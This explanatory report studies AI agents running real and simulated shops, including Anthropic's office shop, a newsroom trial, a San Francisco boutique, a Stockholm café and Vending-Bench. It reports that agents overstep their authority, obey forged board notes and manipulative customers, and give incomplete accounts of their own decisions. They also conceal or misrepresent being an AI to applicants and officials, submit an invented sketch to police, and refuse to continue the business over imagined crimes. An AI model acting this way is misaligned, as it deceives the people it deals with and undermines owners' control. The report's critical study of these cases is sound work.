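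That remark makes ignorance a less convincing excuse here than in the onion case. Claudius evidently had access to the rule that important decisions went through Seymour, but mentioned it only after someone objected. A human manager might also sound out a candidate before asking the boss for approval, though. In any case, the plan made little business sense, and it would have been a poor way for Claudius to start building up a staff for its own advantage. Employing a guard for forty hours a week would have cost $400, nearly as much as the shop took in on the day that Seymour praised.

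Before the new CEO agent was named Seymour, Andon Labs asked Claudius to hold a vote on its name. Petersson recalls that one participant proposed Jimmy Apples and convinced Claudius that he was speaking with Tim Cook, the head of Apple, and that Cook had pledged all his employees' votes. Claudius credited the name with 164,000 votes and called this revolutionary for democracy. In Anthropic's account, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius soon announced that Mihir had been elected the actual CEO.

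The two companies explain this result differently. Anthropic writes that Claudius seemed to confuse naming an agent with choosing an executive, which would make incoherence the cause. Petersson says that a man convinced Claudius that the vote was about who should be CEO and then got his friends to support him, which makes pliability at least as important a cause. Anthropic says that, in the end, the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour, whereas Petersson remembers that the human CEO resigned the next day.

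In either version, Claudius exceeded its authority, because the people running the project had asked it only for a name and had already lined up an agent for the post. But it gave power away and gained nothing, appointing a superior over itself based on votes it had never checked. Testing only for power-gathering would miss this kind of overreach. Such overreach can be just as dangerous, because someone who wanted to control the business would only need to persuade the agent to put him in charge.

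Anthropic describes such episodes as signs of naivety, which seems fair, because no agent knowingly exceeded a limit to gain a benefit, and every episode took place in Slack messages that staff could read. Ignorance can still cause harm, however. With a payroll and no colleague watching, Claudius might have hired a real person at an illegal wage without meaning any harm. Ignorance is also easier to correct than bad intent. One sentence from an employee stopped the onion contract, and another ended the wage negotiations. The shop therefore depended on having a colleague nearby who knew the rule and mentioned it.

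### The newsroom trial

By the autumn, Claudius had become a normal part of the office, and Anthropic's employees had largely stopped trying to trick it. Anthropic therefore offered the shop to The Wall Street Journal to test the agents among hostile customers in a place the company did not control. Joanna Stern, who agreed to the experiment in mid-November 2025 and looked after the machine for three weeks, wrote the newspaper's own account, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025).

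The machine was a cabinet with a large refrigerator attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the agent relied entirely on what people told it or entered on the screen. Stern received the deliveries, stocked the shelves and logged the contents. Claudius started with $1,000 and instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products. It took requests from journalists over Slack, searched for goods and set the prices.

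The newsroom tried both generations of the shop. In the first week, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 without a manager, and Stern had to approve each purchase. It then switched to Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour Cash as its CEO, and could place individual orders of up to $80 without approval.

At first, only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, and the older version of the agent was strict. It said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". It refused to stock cigarettes because of age limits and licensing, and it was wary of selling underwear. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, and the agent became less strict as they negotiated with it.

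Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent hours trying to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", a two-hour event when everything in the machine would be free. It presented the giveaway as market research into how people behave without prices. Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was violating a company rule, which he had made up, about revealing someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero.

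Around the same time, Claudius agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, supposedly for marketing, along with a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz wine. They all arrived, and Claudius gave them away. It also offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray, and the cigarettes and underwear it had earlier objected to. One morning, Stern found a colleague searching beside the machine for cash that Claudius claimed to have left there for her.

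These purchases show that a human check may achieve little. The first version could not buy anything without Stern's approval, so she presumably approved the console and the fish. Unlike a real owner, a journalist writing about an eccentric shopkeeper has no strong reason to stop it from spending its money. Claudius's strict early answers did not offer much protection either, because it reversed the most emphatic one within days. Its refusals to sell drugs had held for a month in Anthropic's office, but the newsroom trial shows that a firm refusal to one customer does not guarantee the same answer after a hundred more messages.

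The second version began well. Seymour stopped the free promotion and waited for sales, and Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with forged documents. One was a PDF meant to prove that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose as well as a profit motive, and that its purpose included "fun, joy and excitement" among the newspaper's employees. The others were notes of a board meeting, which named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

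Claudius recognised the trick and warned Seymour that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt to usurp the CEO's authority. Seymour sensibly told Claudius to demand that one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting, to denounce the notes publicly if nobody did, and to accept no orders based on them in the meantime. But after the two agents discussed the matter further, Seymour accepted the board's decision, although Stern reports no confirmation from any of the four colleagues. Everything in the machine became free again.

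The agents' surrender is more troubling than the earlier giveaways because Claudius had already correctly identified the documents as fakes and Seymour had a workable plan for checking them. Dropping that plan without new evidence was inconsistent, and giving away the stock because a customer wanted them to was too compliant. A real board can suspend a manager, and an agent that ignored a genuine suspension would be a serious problem for its owners. But Seymour was wrong to obey before anyone had shown that the order was real.

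The confirmation might not have helped much anyway, because Seymour's list of people who could vouch for the meeting included Stern and a colleague called Rob, presumably Rob Barry, who had already invented the rule that set the prices to zero. An agent that knows its customers only through Slack needs a way to verify authority that doesn't depend on them, such as a separate channel to the owner.

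Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to the newspaper that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up. As instructions and conversations accumulate, a model can more easily lose track of its goals and limits. This explanation fits Long's 140 messages about the Soviet Union. It fits the board coup less clearly, because the agents still understood their situation when the documents arrived. Petersson's idea that two assistants talk each other into agreement may explain the coup better, since Seymour changed course after a conversation with Claudius. Someone could test this by showing the same forged notes to many fresh copies of the agents and letting only some of them discuss the notes.

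Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, also said that the model in the experiment had fewer safeguards than the versions of Claude that the company sells, which might have resisted more of the requests. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, includes the newsroom trial and classifies the harm as unintentional.

Stern describes the business as bankrupt but gives no closing balance, so the trial's final loss is not quite clear. She writes that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red after the first version's purchases, while the headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. The return of the PlayStation, which costs around $500, may account for much of the difference.

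Graham was pleased with the result and told the newspaper that earlier models would have done far worse. The newsroom trial gives this claim limited support. The newer version recovered from the first giveaway and held out for a while against customers who had already practised on its predecessor, but the outcome was the same. Anthropic also changed the model, the manager and the spending limit at the same time, so the trial cannot show which change made a difference.

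Anthropic's own offices are a more informative comparison. Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash were also part of phase two there, and the chart shows a profit in every week of that autumn. The instructions and product range may have differed, but the most obvious difference was the customers. The journalists had just begun asking for free things, which Anthropic's employees had grown bored with doing.

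## A shop and a café open to the public in 2026

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. An agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, runs Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. An agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, runs a café in Stockholm. Both agents manage human staff, write to strangers and spend money largely on their own. Claudius could do none of this during its first month in Anthropic's office, when it could deal with outside businesses only through Andon Labs.

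### Luna's budget and the rent

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in Cow Hollow, a wealthy San Francisco district, for $7,500 a month. It then put $100,000 in a bank account, gave the AI agent Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article. Luna also had internet access, an email address, a phone line and pictures from the shop's security cameras. Luna chose the stock, the prices, the opening hours and the mural on the wall.

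The store's rent comes to $270,000 over three years, which alone would use up Luna's $100,000 in a little over 13 months. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, a Bloomberg article, describes the lease as Andon Labs' own commitment and the $100,000 as a separate budget for running the store. That suggests the firm pays the rent, but none of the press reports states this outright.

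Luna's estimate of the shop's operating costs seems to include the rent. The estimate, given in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), is roughly $14,300 a month. Two full-time workers at the wages Luna pays, $22 and $24 an hour, would cost about $8,000 a month. Adding the rent brings the total to about $15,500, close to Luna's figure. Without the rent, more than $6,000 of the monthly estimate would be hard to explain.

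Luna may also have borrowed money, though only one of these reports mentions a loan. The Romanian agency Mediafax says in *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin* that the budget fell short and that Luna asked for a loan, which was approved. The article doesn't name the lender or say who approved the loan. If Luna asked Andon Labs, it acted like the restrained kiosk agent. If it applied to a bank on its own initiative, it took on debt for a business that had orders to spend less than $100,000, which would be overreach unless Andon Labs had allowed borrowing. The article also says that Luna needed no approval for its decisions, but this doesn't help settle whom it asked for the loan.

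### What people kept for themselves

Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits. Petersson told Business Insider, as quoted by SFist, that Luna sometimes struggled with such legal matters. The firm legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay. Its staff handle personnel problems, such as what to pay people when Luna cancels their shifts without warning. Petersson says in The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* that the firm would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision.

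Luna handled purchasing and scheduling. About two weeks after the opening, a post titled *On Running a Real Business* appeared under Luna's name in reply to sceptics on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, who suspected a stunt. It lists decisions from one week that, by its account, no human approved beforehand, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, changes to the staff schedule, and deals to sell local art on consignment, where the artist gets paid only if the work sells. When a checkout tool broke, Luna reported the fault to "the Board", which seems to be its name for the people at Andon Labs.

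The post is weak evidence, since its author is the agent whose independence the sceptics doubted. But it matches what the founders told reporters, and some of it can be checked. According to the post, Luna could "technically" fire employees but would work with them first if their performance became a problem, which is roughly what Luna did four months later.

### Hiring without mentioning the manager

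Luna advertised for staff on Indeed, LinkedIn and Craigslist and interviewed applicants by phone. It offered some of them a job after a single call of five to 15 minutes, The Next Web reports, and turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. When an Andon Labs employee asked about this, it replied that leading with this fact "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

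Felix Johnson, who got a job, told NBC Bay Area that he had asked Luna whether he would speak to a human at any point in the hiring process, and that Luna had said no. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, another employee told the journalist Alex Heath that Luna had revealed it was an AI only towards the end of the call, which she found jarring. Mediafax writes that both hires knew from the start of the conversation that their boss would be an AI, but the employee's own recollection is better evidence.

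Luna's explanation makes this one of the more informative episodes in any of the real shops. Luna could see that not disclosing it was an AI would bring a larger pool of good applicants, and it chose not to disclose it. Under the definition of restraint, the remaining question is whether the silence was wrong or unauthorised. Andon Labs has not described giving Luna any rule on disclosure, and Observer calls the matter an ethical grey area. But someone deciding whether to take a job would want to know that the manager is a computer program, and Luna kept quiet because it expected the information to change people's minds. This was over-reach, but it was mild because Luna answered Johnson truthfully when he asked, and his colleague learned the truth before the call was over.

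Petersson thinks the model's training leaves a gap here. He told Sources that Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave contains nothing about AIs that employ people. General rules about honesty in such a document may still cover the case, so the gap doesn't fully excuse the omission.

Luna's account of wages was also incomplete. It paid Johnson $24 an hour and two women $22, and told the New York Times that Johnson had more experience. Johnson told Bloomberg he was paid more because he had negotiated up from Luna's first offer of $21. Both explanations may be true, but an owner who relied on Luna's answer would not have learned that it had raised its offer when an applicant negotiated.

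Luna could watch its staff through still images from a security camera. After it saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook, according to Claw Times' summary of NBC's reporting. Petersson said that this felt dystopian. Luna probably did not exceed its instructions, because Andon Labs had provided the camera and let it write the rules, and many human managers would do the same. But the owner's permission does not settle whether the surveillance was fair to the staff, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, counts it as a direct harm to workers.

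The OECD entry also states that Luna lied about its own actions and made misleading claims. It may have done so, but "lied" implies that Luna knew its statements were false, and Luna made many mistakes in these weeks about what it had ordered and whom it had scheduled.

### Candles and an empty rota

The New York Times found candles "in all shapes, sizes and smells" at the new shop and reported that Luna kept ordering more. Bloomberg's reporter also found too many kinds of scented candle, although the founders told her that Luna was fairly good at managing stock. Ordering more candles when the shelves are already full is hard to defend, even if a large stock can be reasonable when they sell. The most likely cause is that Luna placed new orders without seeing its earlier ones. The founders told the New York Times that they were less impressed with Luna's memory than with its handbook.

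Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. The New York Times suggests that Luna forgot what the covers were for. The Next Web reports that it put the surplus 999 on sale, which could equally have been an attempt to recover some of the money. Either way, the order was a mistake. It broke no rule and lost the shop no opportunity, and it would have been trivial in a large company, but it shows that an unsupervised agent can fill a shop's shelves with unsuitable stock. Luna made a simpler error when it tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with the location menu on Yelp, a local business directory.

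Luna's mistakes in scheduling staff did more damage. SFist writes that Luna forgot to schedule anyone for the opening day, while The Next Web and Claw Times say it was the day after. The New York Times reports that the shop opened on Friday 10 April, so the gap was probably on its first Saturday. Luna emailed its employees to ask whether anyone could come in, and one did. In Bloomberg's account, which may describe the same weekend, Luna decided on a whim not to staff the shop as planned during a peak period, then changed its mind after talking to the team. Luna's behaviour was incoherent whether it lost track of its plan or dropped it for no good reason. Later in April, scheduling errors kept the shop closed for three days in a row.

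Customers also sometimes could not buy anything even when the shop was open. They had to talk to Luna by telephone to learn a price or pay, because Andon Labs wanted people to experience dealing with an AI. In June, two members of a digital psychiatry group at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline. The Next Web reports that the employee on duty could not take cash, a card or a payment by app, because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, during which its payment links failed and it gave contradictory instructions. The mugs arrived broken. The scaffold was partly responsible for these problems because it gave the shop no way to take money without the agent, but the contradictory instructions came from Luna itself.

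Once the phone line worked, Luna held its prices better than one might expect from the discounts Anthropic reported at its office shop. The woman at the register told Sources that bartering was what customers most consistently tried with Luna. Reporters who tested it got firm and rather high quotes, such as $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios, and none of them describes a giveaway. However, nobody has published how often Luna gave in, and a stranger at a shop counter has less time to argue than an office worker who can use Slack all day.

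### The dismissal of an employee

Luna was lenient with its staff. In August 2026, Andon Labs announced what it believed to be the first dismissal of a human employee by an AI manager. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

Luna had written a policy on lateness. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), reprinted from the business magazine Inc., three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But the handbook containing the policy "disappeared" from Luna's memory, as Andon Labs put it, and Luna kept forgiving the late arrivals. According to The Next Web, it warned the worker several times and arranged extra training but took no step that affected the contract.

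Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports two further incidents from Andon Labs' own post of 14 August. The worker asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then withdrew permission, but the worker went anyway. Another time, the worker announced a trip to the store. Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop, but without a body it could do little more to keep the worker from leaving.

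Andon Labs eventually intervened, telling Luna to carry out "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*, Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026) reports that Luna had advised delivering the news in a conversation, which meant a human would have to do it.

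Luna's first answer deserves more credit than it has received. Its policy made a formal written warning the first step, and none of the accounts mentions the worker having already received one. Luna was applying its own rule correctly if the earlier warnings were informal, and the people who pressed it further were rushing the process. If a formal warning was already on file, Luna had lost track of that too.

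The long delay before this was under-reach. Luna had the authority to act and good reason to, since late arrivals had left the shop closed for hours and cost it sales. The lost handbook explains only part of the delay, because a manager doesn't need a written policy to see that someone who is late for most shifts is a problem, and Luna evidently did see it, since it issued warnings. The rest looks like the same pliability that the office shop's agent showed toward customers, this time toward an employee. Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. One of the remaining employees told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his manager "a damn near non-entity".

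It is much less clear that Luna decided to fire anyone. Barmann thinks the people behind the project led it to the decision, and the wording of their prompt supports him. A manager told by the owners to consider whether someone is the right fit can guess what answer they have in mind. Andon Labs acknowledges that it had to nudge Luna, but still says the event changed its view of what current models will do. It also replayed the scenario with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same decision, while weaker ones hesitated more. If those replays contained the same nudge, they measure how readily a model takes a hint as well as how strict it is. Running the same prompt on an employee with a good record would help to separate the two, because an agent that still recommended dismissal would be following the owners' tone rather than the evidence.

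Reports also differ on which model made the recommendation. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model the shop opened with, while Inc. names the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Backlund had told Observer that the firm would try new models as they came out, so Luna may well have changed models during the months of lateness. If so, the agent that forgave the worker and the one that recommended dismissal may have been different models that shared little except a name and a set of notes.

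After losing an unreliable employee, Luna recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview appointment and was possibly under-qualified. Andon Labs thought Luna had moved too quickly.

Petersson told reporters that this episode did not show that an AI boss is harsher than a human one. But he also warned Inc. that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to work for such managers. Luna's conduct gives that forecast little support, because its fault as a manager was tolerating too much.

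### What the boutique earned

Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders were right, and the shop had lost about $13,000 by late April, the New York Times and Bloomberg reported. *Sources* gives the same figure as the amount Luna had spent on running the store, in which case the loss would be smaller by the amount of the shop's sales. Neither version separates the one-off cost of fitting out and stocking a new shop from the cost of poor management.

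Luna's estimate from the spring is more useful. It put monthly revenue at $6,000 to $8,000 and costs at $14,300, a shortfall of $6,300 to $8,300 a month. With $13,000 already gone, the remaining $87,000 would last 10 to 14 months at that rate if it had to cover the rent. If Andon Labs pays the rent separately, the other costs are about $6,800, roughly what customers spend. The shop would then nearly cover its wages and bills, though perhaps not the cost of the goods. So a large part of the loss may come from Andon Labs' decision, before Luna started work, to open a gift shop on an expensive street.

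The figures are also Luna's own, and the agent's mistakes with candle quantities are a reason to doubt them. Bloomberg reports another of its estimates, that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. That is about $15,000 over a month of daily trading, which is consistent with the other estimate.

The Next Web reports that the shop had still not made a profit by mid-August. Andon Labs says it never expected one, but the employee Pirate Wires interviewed that month worried more about Luna's failure to make money than about his colleague's dismissal.

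The business had some successes. T-shirts with the shop's logo sold out in the opening weeks. With Luna's agreement, Johnson started a programme to show local artists' paintings in the store because he thought it needed a human touch. Backlund told Observer that Luna did well at setting prices and handling logistics, and complained that attention to failures hides how capable the agents are. The complaint is reasonable, since finding contractors, hiring staff and filling a shop with saleable goods is far beyond anything Claudius did in the spring of 2025. Luna did most of that work competently, but the shop still lost money.

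### The café in Stockholm

Mona, an AI that runs a café in the Vasastan district of Stockholm, began work on 18 April 2026, according to Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026). It found suppliers, set menu prices, kept the accounts and applied for food permits. It also hired two baristas, who make the coffee and take instructions over Slack. Fortune describes Mona as a lead agent that posted the job listings, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without help.

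The café took in 10,000 Swedish kronor, about $1,068, in its first week. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) later reported total sales of more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Mona spent some of the money on goods the café could not use. It ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones to use in fresh sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and called it the "Hall of Shame", according to Willison's account of Andon Labs' post.

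The egg error was incoherent, since Mona acted as if the kitchen had equipment it lacked. With the tomatoes, Mona had understood a real problem, but its solution treated canned tomatoes as fresh ones that last longer. Both errors would have been obvious to anyone standing in the kitchen, but Mona knew the café only through text, and nobody had to approve its orders before they went out.

Mona's dealings with the authorities had more serious consequences because they involved people who had not agreed to take part. Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to put seating outdoors and enclosed an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, which summarises Willison's criticism, treats this as worse than the wasted food. Officials had to deal with a false document from an applicant that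 could not inspect the street. Mona may have produced the sketch because the form required one, as language models readily fill in missing details. Sending it to the police was still wrong, whether or not Mona grasped that it was invented.

Observer reports that Mona impersonated an employee of Andon Labs when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it believed that officials would give a human priority over an AI. Unlike Claudius, which seemed confused about what it was when it claimed to be wearing a blazer, Mona knew it was an AI and took on a false identity to gain a specific advantage, in a matter where the authorities need to know who is responsible. This is over-reach, and unlike the onion contract or the security job in Anthropic's office, it doesn't look like naivety. The reports don't mention whether the deception got the application handled any faster.

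### What wider access to money changed

Luna and Mona had no check on their purchases like the one at the office shop, so their bad orders were delivered. The boutique lost about $13,000 in its first weeks, compared with about $200 in the office shop's first month. But Luna started with a hundred times as much money as Claudius, so it lost a smaller share, 13% against 20%. The boutique's monthly shortfall comes mostly from rent and wages, and being firmer with customers would not remove those costs.

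Neither agent is known to have used its money to gain power for itself. Luna had a bank card, a phone and the ability to hire, so it could in principle have paid for extra computing power or hired people who answered only to it. The reports instead describe it spending money on candles, mugs and a muralist. Nothing published suggests that Luna considered trying to gain power, which is somewhat reassuring, but it also lost its own staff rota and might have failed if it had tried.

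Access to people was the more important part of the agents' wider access. Luna and Mona wrote to job applicants, suppliers and government offices, who often didn't know they were dealing with an AI. Luna withheld this fact to keep good applicants, and Mona denied it to get quicker attention from officials. Each agent saw that honesty would hurt the business and chose not to be honest. Both failed the nearest thing in the real shops to a direct test of restraint, though two episodes are too few to establish how often such agents would do this.

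## The original vending simulation and its breakdowns

Each of the real shops ran only once, so nobody can tell how Luna would have managed on half the budget, or Claudius with a longer memory. A simulation can run the same business many times with one thing changed. Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, before the office shop opened, allowed such comparisons, and in a few further runs they changed how much money the agent had. The models they tested are long out of date, and Andon Labs has since moved on to Vending-Bench 2, so the scores are only of historical interest. The logs of the failed runs are still useful because they show, message by message, how an agent gets from a small mistake to a breakdown.

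### One machine, $500 and a daily fee

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine with twelve slots, half for small items and half for large ones. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours, and a separate tool skips to the next morning, so the number of simulated days in a run depends on how the agent uses its messages. OpenAI's o3-mini lasted longest, reaching day 222. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time.

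To get stock, the agent uses a search engine to find popular products and nearby wholesalers, then emails the wholesalers. If the address belongs to a real firm, the simulation collects facts about that firm from the web, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model uses them to write a reply, which arrives the next day. The agent orders by sending product names, quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge. The goods arrive in the agent's storeroom a few days later, and the agent receives an email confirming the delivery.

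The main agent cannot fill the machine itself, so it sends written instructions to a sub-agent that acts as an on-site worker. The sub-agent moves goods from the storeroom to the machine, sets prices, collects the cash and counts the remaining stock. The main agent can then ask it what it did.

### How the simulation counts wealth and sales

The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run:

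net worth = cash in hand + cash still in the machine + (wholesale price × unsold units, added up over all products)

Buying stock leaves this figure unchanged, because 100 cans bought at $1 each count as $100 until customers buy them. Selling one for $2 adds $1, and the daily fee subtracts $2.

Customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o makes up a reference price, a number of daily sales at that price, and a price elasticity, which states how strongly sales react when the price moves. Backlund and Petersson describe the calculation in words, and the natural way to write it is:

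sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) ÷ reference price)

As an illustration, a canned drink might have a reference price of $2.00, base sales of 10 cans a day, and an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent raises the price to $2.50, which is 25% above the reference, sales fall by 1.5 × 25%, or 37.5%, to 6.25 cans a day. If a can costs $1.00 wholesale, the daily profit falls from $10.00 to about $9.38. At $2.20, the machine would sell 8.5 cans a day and the profit would be $10.20.

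The simulation then adjusts the result for the day of the week, the month and the weather. It rewards a good variety of products and cuts sales by up to half if the machine offers too many. Finally, it adds random noise, rounds to a whole number and limits sales to what is in the machine. An agent has to work all this out from its instructions and its daily sales.

The price response in Vending-Bench is a language model's guess about how people shop, so a pricing strategy that works in the simulation might fail at a real machine. Later simulations have only partly solved this problem. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted much of their demand model to a commercial vending company's sales records, but they chose the price elasticities themselves and did not check them against real purchases.

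### What nine models earned

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and had one person play the same game.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844.05 | $844.05 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594.02 | $439.20 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582.33 | $420.50 | 473 |
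| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $571.85 | $476.00 | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373.36 | $264.00 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338.08 | $157.25 | 104 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 | 258 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $273.70 | $273.70 | 118 |

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed the business competently. It tracked each product's stock and sales rate, and it noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human player missed. In one email, it ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, citing its stock of 46 cans, average sales of six or seven a day and a weekend peak of eight to ten. It also wrote long daily summaries on its scratchpad but never reread them.

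Much of Sonnet's net worth was unsold stock. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not Sonnet's best run. Sonnet's best run must have beaten its average net worth of $2,218, so at least $1,700 of that run's net worth was in goods or uncollected takings. When the vending machine ran low, Sonnet kept ordering new products even though it had some in the storeroom. The human ended with about as much cash as Sonnet did on average.

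The human, who had never seen the task, played for five hours and got through 67 simulated days, while Sonnet's runs averaged roughly 124. Sonnet gained about $14 a day against the human's $5, so it did not win only by playing longer. But one beginner is a poor measure of what people can do. Comparing worst runs is also unfair to the models, since each had five chances to fail and the human had one. The human said they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. That seems right for a task this simple, but Backlund and Petersson did not test it.

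The averages don't show how much the runs differed. Sonnet increased its net worth in three of its five runs, and o3-mini did so in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash's respectable average came from one good run. In the other four, it failed within days and sold nothing.

Net worth can also make an agent that stopped working look better than one that kept selling. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing but finished with $476, more than the average for four other models. GPT-4o sold 258 items on average and ended with less money. The simulation's clock advances when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that gives up early stops paying the fee and keeps its remaining money.

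### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods were in the storeroom and told the sub-agent to put them in the machine. If the goods had not yet arrived, the sub-agent reported an error. The agents treated this error as a sign of something much worse, where a person would have waited for the email confirming the delivery or checked again in the evening.

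Sonnet's shortest run lasted less than three simulated weeks. After its restocking failed, it also wrongly concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days of unpaid fees. It searched for the machine's support team and emailed an executive team about a "critical system failure", but neither team existed. When nobody helped, it gave formal notice that it was closing the business.

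The simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee. Sonnet was acting as if it had shut the business down, so it treated the fee as theft. It sent urgent complaints about "unauthorized fees" and then addressed a report to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". It counted $24 as stolen and described the remaining $476 as under attack. Sonnet's lowest score was also exactly $476, so this was probably its worst run as well as its shortest.

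Whenever an agent replied without using a tool, the program prompted it to continue its mission. Sonnet refused, answering that the business was dead, that the FBI had its assets, and that "only crimes are occurring". Later it said that the business did not physically exist and that its quantum state had collapsed, and its last reply was empty.

The agent refused to continue the business because it falsely believed that doing so would be criminal. It had money, a supplier and probably a storeroom full of drinks, but its refusal left the owner's machine empty. Since the agent was not turning down anything improper, the refusal was incoherence, though it might look like restraint to a reader who saw nothing else.

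Haiku's quarrel with its supplier grew out of the same kind of error. In its one-second ultimatum, Haiku demanded $30,926.50, including $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of its business. It later told its sub-agent to prepare for small claims court, write a press release and plan a social media campaign, though the sub-agent could only stock the machine, set prices, collect cash and count goods. When Haiku's tally reached 124 days, the claim had risen by $23,594 to $54,520.50. The extra 47 days of fees accounted for $94 of the increase, and nothing else had happened to justify the rest. Meanwhile, the fee was using up money Haiku could have spent on drinks.

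Other models failed more quietly. In its worst run, o3-mini also treated its goods as delivered too early and looked for someone to fix the problem. It then spent the last 1,300 or so messages of the run writing that it would use a tool without calling one. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting balance.

At least one agent recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced early on that the business had failed. Hundreds of messages later, it begged for something else to do and offered to search for cat videos. Soon afterwards, it started writing about itself as a character in a story. The character listlessly opened an email it had already seen and noticed that it was dated after the agent's failed attempt to restock. The agent then asked its sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

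The same pattern appears in other kinds of work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) sorts the mistakes in agents' failed runs into new errors and consequences of earlier ones. Invalid commands and repeated actions are usually consequences. The study concludes that long tasks are risky less because agents make many mistakes than because they rarely catch and correct the first one. In Vending-Bench, agents could usually have corrected the first mistake by checking the storeroom again.

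Agents running Andon Labs' real machines also used wild language. A CEO agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet had to wait for staff to process some refunds by hand. After just over half an hour without an answer, it was writing about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and the annihilation of its "empire", and it filled its task list with similar, meaningless entries. Andon Labs found that such language grows as agents talk to themselves and to each other, until they see so much urgency that they stop using their tools efficiently. The firm did not see any agent act on the talk of empire. Still, a real supplier who received Haiku's emails might have called a lawyer, regardless of what the agent was able to do.

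### Whether memory was to blame

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input cannot by itself explain the breakdowns. Language models often get worse as their input grows, and in Vending-Bench the input grew until it reached a limit of 30,000 tokens. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model reached that limit with the day it stopped selling. Sonnet reached the limit after 51 days on average but kept selling until day 102. For o3-mini, the figures were 52 and 86. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in step and 0 that they were unrelated.

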